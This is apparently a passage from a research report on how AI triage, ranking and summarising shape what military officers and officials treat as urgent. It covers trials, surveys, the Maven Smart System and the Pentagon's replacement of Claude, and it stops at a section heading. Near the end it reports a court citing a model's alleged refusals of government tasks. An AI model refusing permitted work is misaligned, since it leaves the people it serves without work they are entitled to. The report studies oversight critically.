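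The finding does not fully agree with the later comparison, in which knowledge of AI had no detectable effect on following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues modelled the effect of AI background as a straight line, which could miss an effect that rises and then falls. Their sample was also much smaller.

People also responded differently to human and AI advisers. They were more willing to follow a human analyst than an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was described as still being tested.

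### Intelligence from an AI in a crisis

More senior people may also weigh a report differently if they know that an AI produced it. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied this in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making* because little research had examined whether AI affects military decisions. The Cato Institute's notice of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, apparently on the same work, describes survey experiments with US national security practitioners. In hypothetical crises between states, the use of AI by either friendly or rival forces significantly affected their decisions.

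Nitzl and colleagues tested whether AI helps people find what is in the sources. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg studied how decision makers react to knowing that AI was involved, which could matter even if the AI had changed nothing in the report. If a headquarters marks some summaries as machine-written, its commander might give them more or less weight than identical summaries by a captain. Leaving the mark off would avoid this, but would hide something the commander has good reason to know. Survey experiments leave out much of a real crisis, such as a senior official's chance to ask an analyst where a claim came from before acting on it.

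### The US Air Force's trials

The US Air Force has been testing AI with working battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Its trials, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, each bring officers and software developers together in Las Vegas for about two weeks. The results below are the Air Force's own figures, released through its press offices without enough detail for outsiders to check them.

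The first trial, in April 2025, dealt most closely with deciding what is urgent. *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* (Edwards, 2025) describes the trial's subject as the "perceived actionable entity" function, which, as the name suggests, concerns recognising the things in a battle that call for action. The later trials of 2025 dealt with how to respond to those things, so they tested recommendations more than filtering.

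In July 2025, seven teams built software to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

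The programs produced about 300 solutions for each problem, far more than any officer could compare, so their ranking largely determines which one is chosen. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told DefenseScoop that the programs could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Only about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, although Ohlund said that a single correction would have raised this above 90%. The published figures do not show where the invalid recommendations ranked, which matters more than how many there were.

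Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports on the September 2025 trial with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The software planned courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The comparison favours the software because it sets the best system against typical people. Henley does not say who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones a machine had written.

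The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, during that trial. But The War Zone's article on the July trial is headlined *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. People had to simulate the weather by hand, so the programs had to deal with a storm closing an airfield only if somebody announced one.

One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical at first but came to trust the software more as she used it. She described some of its output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. The organisers hoped trust would grow, but this is only good if the officers still noticed what the output lacked. The published accounts do not cover how often they accepted a bad plan. Air Force researchers collected data on the operators' performance and workload during the July trial, and releasing it would help to show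 this.

The series continued in July 2026 with a crew from the Air Force and the Space Force. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) presents this experiment largely as a test of how the two services work together and of a new way of acquiring software.

### What nobody has yet asked officers to do

None of these experiments required anyone to decide what was urgent. Nitzl and colleagues gave their soldiers the commander's questions, so AI could only help answer them. The cadets saw one aircraft at a time and could not overlook it. Most of the Air Force's published results begin with a target or problem that someone had already chosen. As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have had officers read AI summaries or a ranked list of reports and then choose what to tell a commander.

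Errors of omission have gone almost untested with military participants and modern AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure them. Participants who received no advice moved straight on to the next aircraft, so the experiment could not show whether a lack of advice discourages people from taking a second look. The soldiers with deepCOM may well have missed articles because the search did not bring them up, but the scores do not distinguish these from articles missed for lack of time.

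The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they heard the AI's advice, whereas an officer who opens a ranked queue sees the AI's ranking first. The cadets followed the advice in only about 8% of the trials in which it was wrong. The students who searched for toy blocks saw the arrow before choosing, and they chose incorrectly in 87% of the trials in which it was wrong. The tasks were too different for the order to explain the whole gap, but forming a view first probably helps people resist bad advice, so the cadets' results may make ranking software look safer than it is.

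Researchers could directly test whether a program's ranking affects what officers treat as urgent. They could give every officer the same 200 reports and ask for a one-page briefing. Half of the officers would see the reports in the order the program had ranked them, and the other half in order of arrival. One report would contain a serious threat that the program had placed near the bottom. The researchers would count how many officers in each group mentioned the threat and record how high on the page they put it. To test summaries, the researchers could give some officers a version that kept the source's caveats and others a version that left them out.

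Such a test needs more people than the German experiment had. If 72% of officers found the threat without the ranking and 53% with it, as in the nuclear-device experiment of 1998, researchers would need about 100 officers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the gap were 5 percentage points, they would need more than 1,300 in each. Planting many threats in one officer's queue would not reduce these numbers, because after finding the first one the officer would start looking for others. But 236 cadets took part in the aircraft test through a single course, so an armed force could find out in a few weeks whether ranking causes officers to miss a large share of serious threats.

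## Surveys and interviews: what officers and intelligence users say they trust

Experiments with senior commanders and ministers are rare, so most evidence about them comes from asking what they would trust. The two most detailed studies are a survey of American officers at war colleges and interviews with British intelligence staff, followed by an exercise in which senior officials worked through a fictional crisis.

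### What American officers look for

In October 2023, Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). In a conjoint experiment, people rate several imaginary products, each with a random mix of features. Comparing the ratings shows how much each feature raises or lowers the average rating.

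Each officer rated nine versions of an imaginary new AI-enabled technology that the US Army used in a large war against an equal opponent. The versions differed in where the technology operated (on land, in the air or in space), its purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians it killed, how many soldiers it saved, how much it helped the mission, who regulated it and which other country had it. Officers rated their trust in each version on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

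| Change in the technology | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | In points on the original scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| High instead of medium help to the mission | +0.05 | +0.2 |

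Civilian deaths affected trust far more than anything else in the table. Trust did not clearly depend on where the technology operated or whether China, France or another country also had it. Officers were mildly trusting overall. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, a little above the neutral point, while the versions that killed the most civilians averaged 0.47.

*Trust but verify*, Lushenko's shorter account of the survey for the Modern War Institute, describes a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers that does not represent the US military. The effect of civilian deaths is large enough to hold up despite these limits, but the effect of intelligence collection is less certain. The officers seem to have answered carefully, since their answers matched 87% of the time when Lushenko showed them the same version twice.

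### A weapon is not a briefing

Lushenko presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers rated a battlefield technology that killed civilians and saved soldiers, and his shorter account describes the same survey as a study of trust in machines on the battlefield. He argues that the attitudes carry over because senior officers must connect battles to strategy, and invites anyone who disagrees to repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Researchers should do this, because he also cites research in which service members distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room.

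Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, which is the result closest to filtering. This is reasonable for each task on its own, because a wasted drone flight does less harm than a wrong strike. But the decision to strike depends on earlier intelligence, so officers who are strict about the strike and relaxed about the intelligence may let an error through.

The survey also used high precision to mean few false positives, but none of its nine features described how many threats the technology missed. One officer wanted precision above 95% for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". That demand is sensible for a weapon but bad for an alert feed. If users raised the threshold of the program in the earlier example until 95% of its flags were right, it would flag only about 2 of the night's 10 urgent reports instead of 9.

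### Cadets and officers in other countries

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. According to Modern War Institute, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, especially if it greatly helped the mission. This could matter inside a headquarters, where junior officers are likely to operate the software and senior officers to read its output. A captain may pass on an alert that a general, knowing how often the program is wrong, would have wanted checked.

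Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) qualifies the view that young people trust AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, the cadets trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight.

There is little evidence from outside the United States. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and others in which senior British officers weighed largely the same considerations as the American officers in his own research. He also mentions surveys of Australian and South Korean soldiers, but says they are mostly descriptive and not specifically about trust in working with machines. The German soldiers who tried deepCOM rated its features after only half an hour, too soon to show how they would regard it after months of use. American attitudes may not hold in an army with a different command culture, or in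 one already at war.

### What senior British officials asked about the AI

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is a study of people who use finished intelligence rather than weapons. The researchers work with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The government's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the study.

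The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. In January 2024 they ran an exercise for 16 senior officials from various departments. The officials had to respond to a crisis over election security, using assessments presented as relying on a machine-learning classifier that was imaginary but technically plausible.

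The officials questioned the AI's findings much more closely than they normally question other intelligence. A minority asked for technical details, such as how the developers had trained the model, how it had performed in tests and where others had used it before. All the officials were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources people could follow. One said they could not make a policy decision before discussing the model with experts.

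The officials who understood the technology led the discussion, and the others dropped out of parts of it. "I know so little about AI," said one, who did not feel confident enough to decide. The greater scrutiny of the AI therefore came from only some of the people in the room. In a real crisis, the few who felt qualified to speak might also decide how much weight to give the intelligence.

The officials trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. They thought its findings could justify starting an investigation or collecting more information, but could not on their own justify high-stakes action.

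This rule is a prudent way to avoid rash decisions, but it still gives the AI a great deal of influence over what the government treats as urgent. If officials decide what to investigate based on a model's findings, those findings also help determine which matters wait. An official who would never order a strike based only on a classifier's output might still spend the afternoon on a problem it flagged and no time on one it missed.

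### Confidence ratings at face value

British assessments express likelihood in a standard set of words, the Probability Yardstick, and rate analytical confidence separately. Hughes and colleagues write that senior readers have little time, trust the existing checks, and are supposed to take the confidence rating at face value. One interviewee thought a report had failed if its reader needed any skill to interpret it.

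Hughes and colleagues doubt that this can continue once more of the evidence comes from AI. They point to the Covid-19 inquiry, which heard that Boris Johnson had struggled to understand statistics and graphs while he was prime minister. They still want the final product to stay readable for people with no technical knowledge, with further details available on request.

They propose simplifying the technical information in stages. Analysts would see several measures of a model's errors, including its precision and its recall (the share of relevant items it finds). Analysts would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then combine those into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating would influence the wording and confidence level that reach the minister.

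The first simplification could hide the errors that matter most in a filter. If accuracy means the share of reports sorted correctly, the program in the earlier example scores about 95%. A program that never flagged anything would score 99%, because only 10 of the 1,000 reports were urgent. Analysts would see from the recall figure that the second program was useless, but a reader who saw only its accuracy would prefer it.

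A confidence rating describes the evidence behind a judgement. Even a well-made one cannot show a minister that a subject went unassessed because the software ranked the relevant reports too low for anyone to open.

### The uses that nobody mentions

Hughes and colleagues also asked when analysts should tell decision-makers that they had used AI. Most participants thought the finished product usually needed only a statement that AI had contributed. Some uses, such as checking one source against another, might not need a statement at all, since the extra detail could overload the reader. One interviewee worried that information about a tool would lead decision-makers to give it too much weight and disregard other sources.

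The officials in the exercise, by contrast, treated AI findings with more suspicion than usual, so disclosing that a finding came from AI could raise or lower a reader's trust in it.

Interviewees also saw triage and summarising as some of the most valuable uses of AI. Analysts under time pressure already limit their search to the sources that look most relevant, and software could let them cover more. One interviewee warned that not using such tools could lead to an intelligence failure. Hughes and colleagues accept the benefit but add that software tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same material and miss important information elsewhere.

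In the exercise, the officials knew about the classifier because the researchers showed them its verdict. Triage happens before analysts write the assessment, and it leaves officials no verdict to question. The assessment may contain only human judgements, all based on reports that a program selected. The officials' suspicion of AI would then do little to protect them, because nothing in the assessment would show that AI was involved.

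### Why stated trust is weak evidence of behaviour

Lushenko argues that his results contradict earlier claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that officers do not describe themselves that way. However, he defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and the officers made no such decision, since they only read about an imaginary system and gave a numerical rating.

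Attitudes and behaviour have not always matched when researchers have measured both. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft test, the West Point cadets and the civilians had almost the same average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. Attitudes can still be a guide to behaviour, since the US Navy users who distrusted the dimming algorithm did spot-check it.

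People can sincerely support human oversight and still fail to carry it out. An officer may say in a survey that someone should check every alert against the original report. But at three minutes each, checking 59 flagged reports takes about three hours, which is too long to finish before the morning briefing. Balis and O'Neill, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argue that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer an adequate way to create trust in military AI because the technology is so widespread and advancing so fast.

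Distrust can have just as little effect, because an officer who doubts a ranked list still has to start reading somewhere, and the top is the obvious place. Without another ranking or time to read the whole queue, the officer may have no practical way to act on the doubt. Senior officers may also have to adopt a system because their superiors or politicians have chosen it. Lushenko (2023) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that US officers can approve the use of AI they do not trust.

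The setting affects the answers too. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The officials may also have asked hard questions about the AI to avoid looking gullible in front of colleagues from other departments. Lushenko notes that his survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

PNNL, a US government laboratory, reports that it also remains unclear how analysts use a model's own statements of uncertainty, and how far these affect their trust in the system and their reliance on it.

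### What only the users can tell

Surveys and interviews are still the best way to find out what people would demand before accepting a system. They showed that the British officials wanted corroboration from a source they could understand, and that some felt unable to join the discussion, neither of which a record of mouse clicks would have revealed. A developer who knew this might provide a link to the original report instead of a more elaborate accuracy score.

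The studies also show who people think is responsible. Hughes and colleagues conclude that whoever produces an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the AI behind it, which is partly why their participants saw little need to give ministers the details. The American officers commented mostly on the final decision, which several wanted a person to make. Neither group paid much attention to whoever set the program's threshold. The British arrangement also depends on analysts being able to judge the model, which Hughes and colleagues warn could be hard with opaque systems.

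Neither study measured whether decision-makers know when AI has shaped what they read. Asking them is the only way to learn what they believe, but they can report only AI involvement they have noticed. After a morning briefing, a researcher could ask the commander which items a program had selected, moved up the page or reworded, then compare the answers with the system's logs.

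## Systems in service: how armed forces use AI filtering

The Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users in the US military by September 2026. Most public information about it comes from officials and from Palantir, which builds it. They describe in some detail what the software does, but publish very little about how often it is wrong.

### From a drone's camera to a strike option

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains the system using Pentagon demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The guns on the valley road can again serve as an example.

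Maven takes in drone video along with satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added many more, according to CSIS's industry contacts. A computer-vision model searches the drone video for objects it has learned to recognise and draws a yellow box around each one.

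An analyst confirms or rejects each label, and should catch a tractor that the model has labelled as a gun. The analyst will not catch a gun that the model has failed to box unless they also study the rest of the picture.

Confirmed detections appear on a map that also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. Users can ask a language model about the detections in ordinary English. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. In the four-stage model of automation, these tasks are information analysis.

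Once a user selects the guns as a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or launchers that could hit them. The user compares the options by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen.

The table sorts these steps by the kind of filtering involved. The last two columns are an interpretation of CSIS's account.

| Step | Kind of filtering | An error that would be hard to notice |
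|---|---|---|
| Connect the data feeds | Decides what can appear at all | Nobody has connected the patrol's reports |
| Label objects in images | Flagging | A gun under a net has no box |
| Answer questions and draft text | Summarising, sometimes recommending | A brief leaves out "possibly" |
| Match weapons to a target | Ranking and recommending | The best option is missing because its fuel data are old |
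| Send the order | None | – |

In this account, Maven ranks weapons for a target that somebody has already selected. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say such systems can also rank threats, but they are describing a class of software rather than Maven alone. Maven's role in choosing a weapon is therefore clearer than its role in determining which threat an officer sees first.

The most direct evidence about what reaches commanders is in a BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. One source said that officials frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs, which they passed up the chain of command. The source had seen Palantir demonstrate Maven, which is weaker evidence than having written the briefs. If the account is right, a language model helps write the briefs that commanders read.

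### From drone video to 100,000 users

Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme to label drone imagery. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones had recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards.

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020. That test "did not go especially well", according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, but by 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose and struck targets. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences to use it.

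Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a "program of record", a formal programme with its own place in the budget, in a letter of 9 March 2026. The change was due by the end of September. Reuters obtained the letter, and The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* summarises it. The encyclopedia entry *Project Maven* says the wider project gained the same status in November 2023, so Feinberg's decision concerned the Smart System specifically.

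Officials say the number of Maven Smart System users grew from about 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, attributed the latest rise to the war with Iran (quoted in Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He did not say how often people use the system or for what.

About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a training event in August 2026, according to a Marine Corps figure reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). At that time, only certain commands had access, and only through one secret network. An agreement of 1 October opened the system to every Marine command, including the reserves, on any network where its people have authorised access.

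Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Staff no longer copy detections from one screen to another, which must remove many mistakes. But an officer who used several systems might have noticed when two of them disagreed. On a single map, such disagreements are easier to miss if the software resolves them before anyone looks.

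### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that it let 20 people do the work of 2,000. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare a 20-person team at the XVIII Airborne Corps in 2022 with the 2,000 people who did similar targeting work during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. CSIS quotes an assessment of the corps' exercises in 2023 and 2024, which found that roughly 20 people had matched the 2003 team's performance. A blurb on the page for CSET's *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024) makes a similar claim about artillery.

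These three findings should probably count as one because they all come from CSET, which studied the corps with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and employs both Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

The comparison is about staffing and efficiency. None of the three versions includes the number of false targets, the number of real targets missed or any score for decision quality. It also compares an exercise in the 2020s with a war in 2003, and better communications and digital maps would have let a smaller team do the job even without AI. The 20 do not seem to include the engineers who maintain the software or the people who train its models.

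A smaller team also has fewer people who might notice a mistake. If ten people see a wrong label and each independently has a 10% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. With two people, it is 19%. Real staff do not judge independently, so the true difference would be smaller.

Figures from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, suggest that the software has to take over some of the analysis as well as the clerical work. He said that before such software his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. This strongly supports the usual argument that most of the 2,000 were not using their judgement, but 3% of 2,000 people's time is still as much analysis as 60 people could do full time. Twenty people who did nothing but analyse would do a third of that. Cukor was giving a rough impression, and not of the 2003 team in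 particular.

An unnamed NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster, but these figures don't measure whether the targets were right.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the American part of the war was called Operation Epic Fury. Officials and analysts have published three figures for the pace of the strikes. The values in the last two columns of the table are calculated by simple division.

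| Period | Targets | Average per day | One target every |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours (CSIS) | more than 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 96 hours (Terrill) | more than 2,000 | 500 | 3 minutes |
| 38 days (Harper) | 13,000 | 342 | 4 minutes |

Officials have openly said that Maven helped with these strikes, so its use in the war is well established. Several of the BBC's sources said that analysts also used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, through Maven for intelligence work during the war. Mail.ru's *WP* relays, in Russian, a Washington Post report that Claude also helped to plan the operation. According to the Post, the military had used Claude in Maven since late 2024 to identify likely targets, track logistics and summarise intelligence from the field.

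How much Maven contributed to the pace can only be inferred. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system, but does not explain how it reached that figure. The pace of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Planners had time to choose targets before the war, so the first day's rate does not show how quickly they found new ones. The number of targets fell from 1,000 on the first day to an average of about 330 on each of the next three. That is consistent with staff having prepared a list in advance, but also with a shortage of aircraft or a change of plan.

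The published figures also do not show how carefully people checked each target. If one officer had spent ten minutes on every target, the 38-day average would have needed about seven officers a day working eight-hour shifts, which a large command could easily supply. The first day would have needed 21, one more than the entire 20-person team at the XVIII Airborne Corps. The pace alone does not prove that checks were superficial, but a headquarters that copied the corps's staffing would have struggled to give each target that much time.

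Officials told reporters that the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading them all would take 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Almost all of these pages must therefore go unread, and software must largely determine which ones an officer opens. Nobody has published how the software selects pages, or how many important ones it has missed.

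### The case that people still decide

The official position, as Admiral Cooper has stated it, is that humans will always make the final decision. Palantir likewise says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. No published account of Maven contradicts this. In the process CSIS describes, people validate labels, pick the target and order the strike.

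Officials also have a good argument that these people are better placed than their predecessors. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of images from its satellites. Without machines, most of those images would go unexamined. Large human staffs did not always prevent disasters either. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, two years before Project Maven began.

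An officer who approves or rejects 342 targets a day makes a real decision about each one, but makes none about a launcher that never appeared on the map.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rate, and the officials' figures do not support a claim this strong. Terrill (2026) quotes the sentence in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* without adding any measurement to support it.

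The Pentagon has a legitimate reason to keep some of Maven's errors secret, since an enemy could use a published list of the vehicles it tends to miss to choose its own. But the Pentagon could release overall error rates from exercises, or let outside researchers with security clearances check them, without giving away much. CSIS notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found a similar gap in April 2025, when the Pentagon had not yet specified concrete goals for the wider command network that includes Maven, or tracked progress towards them.

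### Reports without sentences

The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit used generative AI in 2024 to summarise situation reports. Two years later, the Marine Corps began phasing out the written reports themselves. Since 7 July 2026, all units have had to report their operations and activities through the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), a tool inside Maven. Marines enter data in set fields instead of writing a narrative, and AI combines the entries into a continuously updated dashboard for commanders.

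ODIN mainly covers the Marines' own activities, so it is not an intelligence system, but it still affects which problems a commander notices. Suppose a company's report used to say, "Bridge passable, but the engineer is unhappy about the eastern pier." A form with the options "open" and "closed" reduces this to "open". Later readers cannot recover the engineer's doubt because nobody wrote it down, whereas a summary would leave the original report on file.

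Set fields can also protect information. A language model might accidentally drop a confidence rating when it shortens a paragraph, but a form that requires the rating will not. This protection depends largely on whether the designers included such a field and a space for comments, and on whether the dashboard displays them. Lieutenant General Jay Bargeron, the Marine Corps' deputy commandant for plans, says the tool should reduce administrative work and get information to decision makers faster. It probably will, since units previously had to write, compile and share documents by hand.

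GenAI.mil, a general-purpose platform that the Marine Corps has opened to all its members, offers commercial language models for unclassified work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) spoke to officials who use it, including one who had told the team not to bring a product to the office if they "haven't run it through AI at least once". The official wanted to force people to learn, but the rule also means that every document that reaches the official has passed through a language model, even if it needed no changes.

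Another official found GenAI.mil disappointing. It could not yet build agents or work inside an email inbox, so tasks that took this person 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The tool is therefore widely available but may not yet sort many officers' incoming messages. Both accounts come from anonymous users at a conference and may not be representative.

### NATO, Ukraine and China

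NATO bought its own version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that plans and runs the alliance's operations. NATO completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 and planned to start using the system within 30 days, according to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*. In September 2025 the British government announced a partnership with Palantir on AI for decision-making and targeting.

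According to the BBC's sources, allies can already use Maven to share intelligence with the United States. This is convenient, but like any shared filter, it carries a risk. If American and allied headquarters both rely on Maven's labels, their agreement that a road is clear may reflect only one assessment. The risk would be smaller if NATO's version used different models or thresholds.

Maven also includes a tool that helps decide what to release to foreign partners. It tracks disclosure rules, uses a language model to help users search them, and automatically sends out releasable products. Disclosure is notoriously slow, so the tool might get warnings to allied commanders hours earlier. They would also depend on the software to apply the rules correctly, and could not easily tell whether a lack of reports meant that little was happening or that the software had withheld them.

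Ukraine has adopted a system called Delta, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place in the same broad category as Maven and Israel's Gospel and Lavender. All of them combine intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets. The systems differ a great deal, so Maven's figures are not a reliable guide to Delta.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe Chinese experiments with decision-support systems at both the tactical and strategic levels. Because these are experiments rather than systems in service, it would be premature to conclude that Chinese commanders already depend on AI to identify what is urgent.

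### Who sets the filter

In doctrine, the commander decides what is urgent by approving the priority intelligence requirements. In Maven several other groups also influence this.

Units can build their own dashboards and rearrange the order of work to suit their commander. A commander worried about the eastern flank could therefore have a display devoted to it without waiting for Palantir's next update. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at Harper's conference that users take the process and reconstruct it. The XVIII Airborne Corps had its operators develop the software alongside engineers, and the Marine Corps is encouraging each command to appoint someone to lead its use of Maven.

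But a new display still shows only what the computer-vision models have been trained to find. The NGA became responsible for producing those models in 2022. Feinberg's memo moved oversight of the Smart System to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. CSIS does not say who sets the threshold for drawing a yellow box.

Palantir builds the interface that displays all of this and the layer that connects Maven to language models. Its commercial customers can pick a model from a catalogue, but the choice on classified networks was much narrower because Anthropic was for a long time the only leading developer whose models ran there. Even small design choices by Palantir, such as whether an option's drawbacks appear beside it or one click away, could affect what an officer notices.

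The language model's developer has the least visible influence. Training determines how the model summarises, how readily it expresses doubt and which requests it refuses. The developer's influence became a legal question when Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. A federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited the model's alleged refusals of government tasks, which Anthropic later resolved.

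The judges split two to one in a bitter contract dispute, so the ruling is not an engineering assessment. But its reasoning about training applies to every developer. OpenAI, Google and xAI also train and update their models, and a headquarters that uses them relies on those companies' choices.

The Pentagon may want to make more of these choices itself. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari*, relaying *MIT Technology Review*, describes a plan to train companies' models on classified surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in a secure data centre. Such a model should have more military knowledge than one trained on the public internet, but it might also learn the habits of the staffs who wrote the reports, including what they tended to consider unimportant.

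### Replacing Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon changed the language model inside Maven during a war because of a dispute over how the model could be used, not because of the quality of its summaries. The Pentagon wanted to use the model, Anthropic's Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

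Accounts of what happened next conflict. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports the same statement. Michael may have meant that most users had switched while some functions still ran on Claude. Outsiders cannot tell which model wrote a given brief in the summer of 2026, and the brief's readers may not have been able to either.

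Lauren Kahn of CSET, who co-wrote the study of West Point cadets, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are not "plug and play". Engineers have to connect a new model to the data, get it working on classified networks, and find out whether it behaves like the old one.

There is good reason to think it may not. The models in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests differed widely in how often they overstated the same medical abstracts, although they are older than the models the military was using in 2026.

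Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, which is a reason to treat his claims with caution. Even if he was right, users' preferences are a poor test of whether a model keeps caveats in its summaries, because a summary without them is quicker to read and may well be more pleasant.

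His wider plan is to stop relying on a single model, which makes sense because no one company's decision or failure would then leave the military without a tool. Using several models could also restore some of the redundancy that is lost when everyone shares one filter, provided that somebody compares their output on the same reports. If each headquarters uses whichever model it prefers, two commanders may receive different accounts of the same night and not know that the software caused the difference.

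The dispute continued into November. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael had ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. In a television interview on 20 November, transcribed in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for its supply chain, a narrower claim than the October statement that all use had ceased. Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's ruling, so the model behind Maven's summaries could in principle change again. Any headquarters that had measured how often its briefs lose a caveat would then have to repeat the measurement.

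## Case reports: incidents in which a system's output or silence mattered

Armed forces publish few figures on how often their software is wrong, so outsiders learn about its failures mostly from incidents bad enough to prompt an inquiry or a leak. Some of the incidents below involved radar or a warship's combat system rather than AI, but the people in them faced the same problem of deciding how far to believe a display.

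### Two warships that fired on the wrong aircraft

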